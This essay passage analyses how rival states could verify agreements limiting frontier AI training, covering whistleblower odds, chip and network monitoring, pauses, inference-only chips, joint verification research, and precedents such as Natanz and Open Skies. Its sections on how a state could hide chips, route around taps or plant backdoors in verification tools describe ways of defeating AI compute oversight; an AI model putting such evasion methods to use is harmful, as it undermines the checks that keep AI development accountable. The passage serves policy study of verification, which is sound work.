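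Intelligence about AI is harder to collect than about missiles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few chips. Intercepting internet traffic may not help much, because most of the data exchanged during training stays inside the data centre.

Even good intelligence may be hard to use, because showing the evidence may expose the agent who supplied it. If A withholds the evidence, other countries have to take its word, and B can say that A made up the accusation. A challenge inspection can solve this problem, because A has to name only the place, and the inspectors can then gather evidence that everyone may see.

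### How long can many people keep a secret?

Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. The chance that the secret lasts two years is below 2%. On these figures, B could hardly hope to hide a large project.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used conspiracies that had been exposed to estimate a rate of about four in a million per person per year, choosing values that favoured the conspirators. At that rate, 200 people would have a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret for a year. Grimes's conclusion that large conspiracies tend to collapse concerns thousands of people over decades, or hundreds of thousands over a few years,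 so it does not apply to 200 people hiding a data centre for 18 months.

(The formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives 42% instead of 13% for the same 200 people and 1%. It treats the group's yearly chance of a leak as a continuous rate, so the answer changes if one counts in months. Multiplying the individual chances avoids this.)

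The assumption of independence is probably the weaker of the two. B would choose people for their loyalty, watch all of them and threaten all of them with the same punishment, so if one stayed silent, the others would tend to as well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B has picked a group in which nobody would ever talk, and that otherwise each member has a 2% chance of disclosing the secret each year. The average chance per member is still 1% a year, but the probability that nobody discloses the secret in the first year rises from 13% to 51%. Over five years it is still 50%, compared with less than one in 20,000 if disclosures were independent.

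People's decisions to speak out can also affect each other in ways that help A. If one person speaks out and reaches safety, others may follow. Whistleblower protections are partly meant to encourage this, and A can do more to change people's willingness to talk than to change how many people know about undeclared chips or data centres.

AI may reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research would weaken every method that depends on staff, although people would still have to build and run the data centres. If each person had a 1% chance per year of exposing the secret, a secret known to only 20 people would have an 82% chance of lasting a year. They mention that AI systems could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a government that controlled its own models could remove that behaviour.

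### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. By most accounts, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions and some intelligence reports, but no senior scientist from the programme reached them until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

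The simple formula greatly overestimates disclosures here. If 30,000 people had each had a 1% chance of disclosing the programme every year, there would have been about 300 disclosures in the first year. But about 15 years passed before Pasechnik's, which suggests a rate of roughly two in a million per person per year, close to Grimes's figure. Many employees did not know what their work was for, so it is fairer to count only those who did. If a tenth of the employees knew, the rate was about 20 in a million. At that rate, a project with 200 insiders would have a 0.4% chance of being exposed in a year.

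Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country or contact a foreign official, and the convention gave nobody a safe way to report a violation. The regular private meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would presumably have led to more disclosures, though no one can say how many.

There was also physical evidence, because anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it. The convention had no provision for on-site inspections. American and British inspectors first visited Biopreparat's institutes in January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik's defection, and their hosts still denied everything. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

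### Iran's plant at Natanz

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near the town of Natanz. The facility was a uranium enrichment plant with underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges, and it had been under construction for perhaps two years. Nobody has established publicly how the group found out. According to some accounts, a foreign intelligence service gave it the information, and American agencies may already have been watching the site.

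The discovery of Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz is a more hopeful precedent, because several kinds of evidence supported each other. Human sources or intelligence pointed to the site, commercial satellite images showed the construction, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had the authority to visit. But Iran later admitted that it had been working on centrifuges since 1985. That research needed only small workshops and stayed hidden for about 17 years, while the large plant was discovered within a couple of years. If computing needs continue to fall, hidden AI projects will become more like the workshops, which were small and hard to find.

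Iran could also argue that it had not yet broken its duty to declare Natanz, because the rules it then followed required it to give the agency design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring states to declare a large data centre when construction begins.

The agency's inspectors did not see Natanz until February 2003, six months after the announcement. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10^25 FLOP, and B could then move the chips elsewhere. Delay did less damage in Iran's case because uranium leaves traces. When inspectors sampled the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran in 2003, they found particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. An empty data centre has no comparable residue, so inspectors who arrived too late would have to rely on delivery records,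 electricity bills and the people who had worked there.

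## How the methods combine in three sample agreements

No single method is enough against a state determined to cheat, so A would use several together. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that A could rely on any one of them for all four verification tasks and keep the others as backups.

| Layer | What it covers | How ready it is | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Declared work, tests and all use of known chips; hidden chips only if every chip needs permission to run | Some features on sale, but not secure against a state | Physical attacks, or a chip maker that helps B |
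| Network taps | Declared work and use of known data centres; hidden ones only if servers need permission to run | Early designs and simulations | A route around the tap, or a violation too small for the sample |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | Declared work and use of known data centres; hidden ones by tracking chips from the factory | Tests on single chips; trusted clusters still to be built | Measurement error, or a false reference recording |
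| Whistleblower programmes | All four tasks | Could start soon | A small, loyal or frightened group |
| Interviews with staff | All four tasks | Could start soon | People who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | All four tasks | In use | Good counter-intelligence |

The three technical layers are weakest against hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that chips with built-in locks help only after A has found the factories that make chips, and perhaps the older clusters without locks. All three layers therefore depend on largely the same search for chips, and if that search is poor, another way of checking declared training adds little.

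### What independent layers add

Suppose three layers each catch a certain violation 60% of the time and fail independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4^3, or 6.4%, so together they catch it about 94% of the time. False alarms add up as well. If each layer wrongly flags an honest B in 2% of years, B faces at least one false alarm in about 6% of years (1 − 0.98^3).

A could reduce false alarms by waiting until two layers raise an alarm. It would then catch the violation only 65% of the time, but it would wrongly suspect an honest B in about 0.1% of years. A sensible compromise is for A to ask questions after one alarm and accuse B only after two.

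These figures are too optimistic if the layers share a weakness. Taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted cluster, so a flaw in the cluster would undermine both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if B needs only a few loyal people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B's plan defeats all three layers, and that otherwise each layer catches B 86% of the time. Each layer alone still catches B 60% of the time overall, but all three together catch B only 70% of the time. More layers with the same weakness would hardly help.

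Layers can also strengthen each other. B needs engineers to defeat a chip's security features, and any of them might reveal the plan. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because changes need several approvals and staff test the chips for anomalies. A would therefore gain more from combining sensors with a whistleblower programme than from installing two kinds of sensor.

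### When cheating does not pay

A does not have to catch every violation if the risk of getting caught is enough to put B off. Let p be the chance that A catches B, L what B then loses, and G what B gains if it gets away with it. Cheating does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)G,

or, rearranged, when p is greater than G / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, p must exceed 25%, so a single layer that works 60% of the time is more than enough.

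If B instead expects secret training to bring lasting military superiority, and G is 300, p must exceed 91%. Three independent layers would just exceed that, but the three layers with a shared weakness would deter B only if G were about 70 or less.

Slow detection makes deterrence harder still. The formula applies only if B gains nothing when A catches it. If A finds out only after B has finished the training and used the model, B keeps the gain, and the condition for deterrence becomes pL > G. With G = 10 and L = 30, p must now exceed 33% instead of 25%. If G is larger than L, B would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

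B may also doubt that it would face the full penalty. Baker and colleagues list responses that include breaking the agreement in return, sanctions, export controls and even attacks, most of which would hurt A too. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A would carry them out, L falls from 30 to 15 and p must exceed 40%.

### Release only after agreed tests

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has ranked some possible agreements by political difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI systems harder still.

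Under the agreement to test before release, B would declare each large model in advance, give A a commitment to its weights, and name the data centres that would run it. A's tests would run in a protected facility. After release, A would send disguised requests to B's service and have a sample of replies rerun with the committed weights.

A can skip some checks because this rule does not restrict training. Baker and colleagues point out that for a rule about deployment, A has to establish how much computing B uses to run models and then check only that computing.

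Some of this is possible now. B cannot hide a service with millions of users, and A's own staff can use it. B could also let observers from A watch tests on B's premises. The rest requires a facility that does not yet exist, where A could run secret tests on B's secret weights and both governments would trust the result.

A would still know little about models that B never offers to the public. Baker and colleagues list disinformation, cyber attacks and unsafe AI research as large-scale uses that a check of public products would not detect. They also doubt that a model must run at large scale to be dangerous. If B openly publishes the weights of an untested model, A will probably notice within hours, but by then people will have copied the weights, which no penalty can undo.

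### A cap on training or on AI research

A cap on training could limit the size of each run or the total for a year. B would declare all its chips, provide a record of every large training run, and say how much chip time went to other work. A would rerun parts of the recorded runs and check that the chip time adds up.

A would only have to verify that B's other chips were not training, not what they were doing in detail. Baker and colleagues suggest that some chips could be locked into small groups that are impractical for training. A cap on the number of chips each state owns would be even simpler, because A would only need to count B's chips and look for hidden ones. But the cap would restrict hospitals and weather forecasters as much as AI companies.

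A cap on the share of computing used for AI research is much harder to check. B would have to sort all its work by purpose, as in the compute allocation disclosures that Lifland proposes. A model that answers customers and a model that designs experiments are both running inference, so A could not tell them apart with a power meter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that inference takes relatively few chips, so a verifier could be confident only if it monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. It also suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs for new methods. This would show them some of B's most valuable ideas, so B would have a strong reason to refuse.

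Governments could start with their own companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, beginning with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would also work internationally. Inspectors would work alongside employees in labs and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand. The article compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison is persuasive for a large run in a building the inspectors can enter, but less so for research that B has labelled as something else or for chips the inspectors have never seen.

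### A halt to new training

Under the third agreement, neither state trains new models but both keep running the ones they have. B would declare its chips, any work unrelated to AI, and the models it is allowed to run, with commitments to their weights. Any training would be a violation, so A would not have to estimate how much computation it took. This suits power sensors, which are better at recognising training than at measuring it. However, the states would have to decide whether B may fine-tune a model to fix a safety problem. If they allow it, A would need a way to tell repairs from improvements.

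Customers would keep their existing services. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects no "material slowdown" in the AI companies' growth from a pause in new development (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

A pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project wrote the plan to give the industry time to develop safely. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a pause holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so each year a country that cheated could overtake the frozen models in less time.

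Suppose the forbidden run would take B a year when the pause begins, and B's computing power doubles annually. After two years, the run would take three months. After five, it would take 11 days. If A needs three months to notice and respond, it has no time to spare after the second year.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around this interval. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

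### Switching chips off

A can avoid most of the detailed monitoring if B switches chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) recommends this for any chip whose work a verifier cannot check. The operator cuts the power, and the verifier continuously confirms that the chip stays off. As a last resort, the operator can shut down the whole facility from a single point. A needs meters, cameras and seals for this, but none of B's secrets, so the two states could start immediately with their declared data centres.

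This solution would be expensive. If A could verify the work of only 60,000 of B's 100,000 chips, the other 40,000 would sit idle. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $1.2 billion.

B could also expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100s finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week. The two sides could gain time by removing essential parts from the servers and storing them in a third country, but B would have to trust that country to return them.

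### Chips that cannot practically train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. These would restrict some of the operations that training requires, and they could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

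One version builds the weights of an approved model into the chip's circuits, where training cannot change them. Such chips exist, but few companies want them because better models soon come out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause would make them more attractive. In the English version, published in Mint as *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for some training-capable chips.

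This appeals to A because A would have to check only what kind of chip B has, not what the chip is doing. Inspectors could do much of this checking at the factory and by taking apart a random sample of chips. B's training capacity would also stop growing, which would remove much of the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes. But independent experts would have to try to train models on each new design before either side could rely on it.

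Existing chips could still train models until their owners retired them, so A would need ordinary monitoring for years. Fithian expects most of these chips to be easy to trace, because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. Those reports would not help much against a government hiding its own chips.

He also argues that cheating on a scale that matters would be very hard to hide. By his estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. That is a good argument today, but the same training run will need fewer chips as methods improve. A run like Astra's would still need at least 10,000 of the same chips after ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year. Published estimates of past progress start at about 70% a year. A pause would probably slow this research, though nobody knows by how much. Eichengreen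 and his co-authors acknowledge that how long the pause could last depends partly on how fast efficiency improves.

### Objections to a halt

Stopping training does not stop all progress. In *Ban the H20*, Somala argued that inference was becoming a main source of new capabilities. Reasoning models do better when they use more computation on a problem, and AI agents can do AI research. Holliday responds to the worry about self-improvement by arguing that a model could not train its successor on inference-only chips. But the model could still find better training methods, which B could use on hidden chips or as soon as the pause ended.

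Smaller AI companies object that a freeze would protect the market leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at a UAE-backed institute that develops open-source AI, says that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. These critics spoke before the chip proposal came out, but their objection applies even more to chips that run only approved models, because the makers of those models might face no new competitors for ten years.

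The same problem arises between states, because a halt preserves the lead of whichever country is ahead, and the other might prefer a cap that would let it catch up. The chip proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian says that imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder.

### Acting on an ambiguous finding

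Most alarms will not prove that B has broken the agreement. Suppose B cheats in 5% of years, and A has the three independent layers from the earlier example. The chance that B is cheating is about 46% in a year when at least one layer raises an alarm, and 97% in a year when at least two do.

Baker and colleagues describe several steps A could take, from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Ask B for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
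2. Concentrate ordinary checks on the suspicious site, for example by rerunning a larger sample of its work.
3. Use more intrusive methods. The tests could release more information, or people could read B's records, starting with B's own staff.
4. Demand that B switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of the penalty, so that B cannot profit from many small violations that are each too doubtful to punish in full.

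The agreement should set deadlines for these steps. If B is allowed two months to answer a question, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete two runs of 10^25 FLOP before A begins a closer investigation.

A may also have to work out whether a company in B broke the rules without B's government knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. If B's government reports the company promptly, the government was probably not involved. If it doesn't report a violation it should have noticed, A has reason to suspect it was involved.

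### Preventing abuse

A state could use verification equipment to steal secrets or sabotage data centres, and records of AI use could help a government watch its own citizens. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale work, which would exclude most universities and small companies. They would also have both states use the same simple, published designs for taps and sensors, and take some devices apart to look for hidden functions. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for A to send a command to thousands of them at once.

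Private conversations need protection too. If A picked its random sample of fingerprints immediately, B would have to store only the conversations in that sample. B could also delete those conversations after a few days if A found no discrepancy.

B might trust an international body to do the checking more than it would trust A's officials, but such a body would take longer to set up and would have no intelligence service. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

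Control over what chips may run would concentrate power the most. If inference-only chips accept only approved models, whoever approves the models decides which AI everyone else can use. If the parties had to approve models jointly, that power would be limited, but any party could refuse, as with chip licences.

For licensed chips, Baker and colleagues propose that a small set of B's own chips issue the licences while A monitors all communication with that set. A hidden data centre would need licences too, so A would see more requests than B's declared chips could explain. A could not block licences or shut anything down. Sabotaging the issuing chips could still cut off B's licences, so B would keep spare issuing chips in secure places.

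## Why rivals might cooperate on verification research

Many of the tools these agreements need do not exist yet, such as a trusted cluster or a network tap that both governments accept. A could develop them alone, but B would then have to allow a device designed by its rival into its most valuable data centres. The two states might do better to develop the tools together, provided the joint work did not reveal too much.

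Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors considered that risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and concluded that verification research may be better suited to cooperation between rivals than some other kinds of AI safety research. All of them worked at Western institutions, so the paper mostly reflects one side's view.

### Four risks of working with a rival

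Bucknall and colleagues count both joint projects and separate work towards an agreed goal as cooperation. They see four risks in it.

1. The research may make AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. This makes models safer, but it also makes them more useful. A state that hoped to be the only one with a new capability would not want it to come out of a shared project.
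2. The research may help the rival more. A state that is behind could catch up by using the results, or the knowledge and equipment its partner provides for the project.
3. The work may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, for example, researchers might need to know where those networks are weak.
4. A partner may use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

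They then judged four areas of research against these risks: verification, shared protocols (written procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents), infrastructure (computers and software for safety research), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system without improving the system | Minimal: the two sides can check only properties they both already know about | Minimal to moderate: hardware work could reveal designs, though some methods don't depend on them | Minimal to moderate: a rival could hide a backdoor, but open development makes this harder |
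| Shared protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides already have that knowledge | Minimal: the two sides can leave out sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools help capability research too, but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own projects, though its partners might notice | Moderate: the work may require details of existing national systems | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
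| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: techniques for drawing out a model's full ability help developers a little | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: tests about weapons or hacking contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing gives a rival access to a model, though it would probably not do harm unnoticed |

Shared protocols have the lowest risk and verification the second lowest, but the differences are small. Verification and evaluations are half a step apart in three columns and equal in the fourth, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The comparison covers only four areas, so it cannot show that verification suits rivals better than most AI safety research does. Verification plausibly does suit them better than research on making models more reliable or obedient, because that research aims to improve the models themselves,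 but nobody has made the comparison.

Bucknall and colleagues also say that they did not investigate the benefits of each area. A ranking by risk alone favours work in which little is at stake. For example, the two governments could agree on a definition of an "AI incident" with almost no risk, but A would still have no way to check what B was training.

The areas also overlap, because an agreement to test models before release depends on evaluations, which carry more risk. A and B can avoid some of that risk by collaborating only on the protected facility that runs the tests, while each writes its own test questions in private.

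### What joint development adds

The paper's positive case for cooperation rests on trust and compatibility. Engineers who helped design a network tap know what each part does and can build a copy to compare with the one in their data centre, so they do not have to take the other side's word for it. Bucknall and colleagues want cooperation to start at the lowest possible level, because the result of a check depends on everything beneath it, including the program, the firmware and the chip.

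A tool must also work on both sides' equipment. The experiments with power sensors used Nvidia chips, so nobody knows whether the same classifiers would detect training on Huawei's. Software that makes reruns match exactly is of limited use to A and B if it supports only one side's chips. Each side can test the tools on its own hardware much more easily than on its rival's.

Rivals also have a reason to start this research before they reach any agreement. Harack and colleagues argue that verification expands the range of deals governments can make, as new ways of checking missiles did late in the Cold War. If a crisis persuaded both governments to accept limits, they could not wait the few years it would take to build the tools. Amodo likewise wants research teams to aim for "radical optionality", with several verification schemes ready instead of a single plan.

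A state can do some verification research alone. Project Vela, which Amodo cites as a model, was an American programme to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then count missiles without the other side's help. A can develop better satellite analysis alone. The case for joint work is strongest for equipment that has to go inside B's buildings.

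### How the risks differ by method

Methods for verifying how much computing a training run used carry the least risk, because knowing how to confirm that a run used 10^25 FLOP does not help anyone train a better model. Research on power sensors carries similarly little risk, since much of it can use openly released models on chips that anyone can buy.

Software for exact reruns is a partial exception because it also helps developers find bugs and can make training faster. A joint project to improve it might therefore speed up AI development slightly. If the partners publish the results, neither gains an advantage over the other, so the speedup would mainly concern people who want AI to advance more slowly everywhere.

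Security features inside a chip are a much more sensitive subject. Engineers designing them together may need to know how the chip works, and American law already restricts what they can share with China. A monitor that sits outside the chip and does not depend on its design avoids most of this problem.

Inspecting a data centre may reveal its security arrangements, but researching how to inspect one carries much less of that risk. The two states could develop the procedures in an old data centre, or one built for the purpose, and find out what inspectors learn by accident before either state lets them into a working one.

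Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Bucknall and colleagues warn that one such method, model checking, could reveal properties of an AI model that its developer did not know about, which might help a rival improve its own models. This risk is remote for now because they also consider these methods badly underdeveloped for language models. The risk does not arise when researchers use formal methods on the checking tool itself, as Anthropic did with the FlashProve protocol.

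The riskiest research is on getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. So a technique that exposes a model's hidden ability may also make the model more useful. A and B both need such techniques but would probably have to develop many of them separately.

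### Hidden backdoors

A state that helps build a verification tool could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools openly and offering large bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). They claim only that this would make a planted flaw more likely to be found, and the history of open software supports that claim.

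In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the program's maintainer before inserting the backdoor. Freund noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than usual, and he could trace the cause because the software was open. He caught the backdoor within weeks of its release. But he was not looking for one, and a more careful attacker might not have slowed the login.

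An older case is more worrying because it involved a government and a published standard. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a method for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted. Because the method was public, two cryptographers were able to show a year later that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key to it. But the standards agency did not withdraw the method until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that such a key existed.

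Bounties are also unlikely to persuade A to report a flaw that would let it cheat undetected, because the flaw would probably be worth more to A than any payment. This problem is less serious for backdoors that B has planted, because A has every reason to find and expose those. Accidental flaws are harder to deal with, since A and B might each discover the same one and keep quiet. Independent researchers and neutral governments would have to find it, and they would need enough money and access to search thoroughly.

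Open development works best for simple devices, such as a small circuit that computes commitments. It covers only the design, so rivals would still be suspicious of each other's chip suppliers.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The best precedent for joint research is an experiment that American and Soviet scientists carried out in 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The United States favoured putting a cable in a hole near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, since the speed depends on the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union favoured seismic stations, which can be far away, though analysts then have to allow for differences in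 the rock.

In August, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Each side could compare the methods on the same explosions. The governments then negotiated new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

The experiment shows that rivals can test measuring equipment together at some of their most secret sites, and that this can help settle a technical argument. An AI version might have A and B run an agreed training job in each other's data centres and compare what their sensors record. But the experiment does not show that research leads to limits, because both governments had accepted the 150-kiloton limit 14 years earlier and Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to improve relations. The scientists also had to measure only one thing, the size of an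 explosion that nobody could mistake for civilian work.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Before a flight, the country to be observed could inspect the aircraft to confirm that it carried only approved sensors with an agreed resolution. That country could also require the visitors to use an aircraft it supplied. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as an example of states restricting a check to information they have agreed to reveal.

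The treaty's limits on what a camera could record are the part most relevant to AI. A and B could similarly specify how often a power sensor takes a reading, or how many bits a testing program releases.

The treaty's political history is less encouraging. President Eisenhower first proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. According to War on the Rocks, his plan promised an "intelligence windfall" at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. The treaty came only after the Cold War ended. Despite its good technical rules, the United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

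### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. *Keep your enemies safer* (Bucknall et al.), which draws on Ding (2024), adds that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

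The case shows that a leading state may help a rival when its own safety depends on the rival's equipment. It offers little evidence about joint research, because the information went one way and the United States never had to rely on a Soviet lock to confirm that the Soviet Union was keeping a promise. Much of the hardware for AI verification is also complex.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from it. Early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but the United States must not advance China's AI while helping to make it safer. RAND suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management or incident reporting instead of technical subjects. Bucknall and colleagues similarly consider shared protocols low risk. However, avoiding technical subjects would leave both sides unable to check whether the other is complying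 with an agreement.

### The American and Chinese record

These precedents involve the Soviet Union or Russia, and the history with China is more mixed. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how nuclear cooperation grew out of the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material. That exchange collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied.

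Later projects kept to less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers worked with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. The US and Chinese governments also opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing about ten years ago. The nonprofit NTI reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

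Contact between experts has thus outlasted official programmes. It helps keep ideas alive, but A and B would eventually need their governments' permission to test equipment in a real data centre.

### Enough to verify, enough to attack

The most serious objection is that the checks this research is meant to make possible may not be able to catch cheating without revealing too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough for one state to catch its rival cheating often reveals so much that the state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the rival.

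The first requirement sets a minimum for detection. In a slightly simplified version of their model, B has no reason to cheat if

[s + d(1 − s)]V ≥ sG − c,

where s is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that A detects an unfinished one, V is the value the agreement creates, G is what B would gain from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the effort. The left side is what B expects to lose, because the agreement ends if A detects the effort or if it succeeds and becomes obvious.

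Suppose V = 20, G = 100, c = 1 and s = 10%. Then d must be at least 39%. If the most revealing inspections B can safely allow would detect cheating only 30% of the time, no agreement is possible. If B can safely allow inspections that detect it 60% of the time, any d between 39% and 60% would work. This range shrinks quickly when cheating is faster. If s rises to 20%, A needs to detect 94% of attempts. This is a problem for AI because a secret training run could succeed within weeks.

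Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections in Iraq that would have covered the office responsible for his personal security. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state may also want to hide that it has fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe.

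AI chips also resemble the aircraft factories of the 1930s in that governments could not tell where civilian production ended and military production began. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A data centre may serve hospitals and the armed forces on the same machines, so inspecting either use can expose the other.

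In the 1980s, better verification tools made possible an arms treaty that the inspections first proposed would have prevented. Early in the decade, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on more limited visits and a sensor at one factory, which could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides came to see the risk of these measures as mild, and they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

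Digital checks could in principle go further, since the testing programs described earlier need to reveal only a pass or fail. States can also reduce what a check exposes by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector, though both states would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and had not been infiltrated by the other's spies. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't show that it will succeed, because someone still has to build a tool that reveals little even when a capable government tries to extract more.

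Some of the trade-off would remain in any case. Outsiders can learn a good deal about American data centres from permits and company reports, whereas China publishes less. The United States might therefore learn more than China from an identical check in both countries. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to resist inspections.

### Whether the leader wants limits

A state that expects to win may see no reason to accept limits, however well it could verify them. It may even prefer that verification remain difficult, because without the tools its leaders can truthfully say that a pause is impossible to check. Once the tools work, its leaders have to give another reason for refusing.

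Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for developing verification technology faster and for extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power. These aims are compatible from Washington's point of view, but Beijing may see verification as a way to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. War on the Rocks lends support to that suspicion by arguing that Washington has favoured nuclear treaties that lock in American advantages.

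An unequal bargain can break down. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of large warships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan abandoned the treaty in the 1930s.

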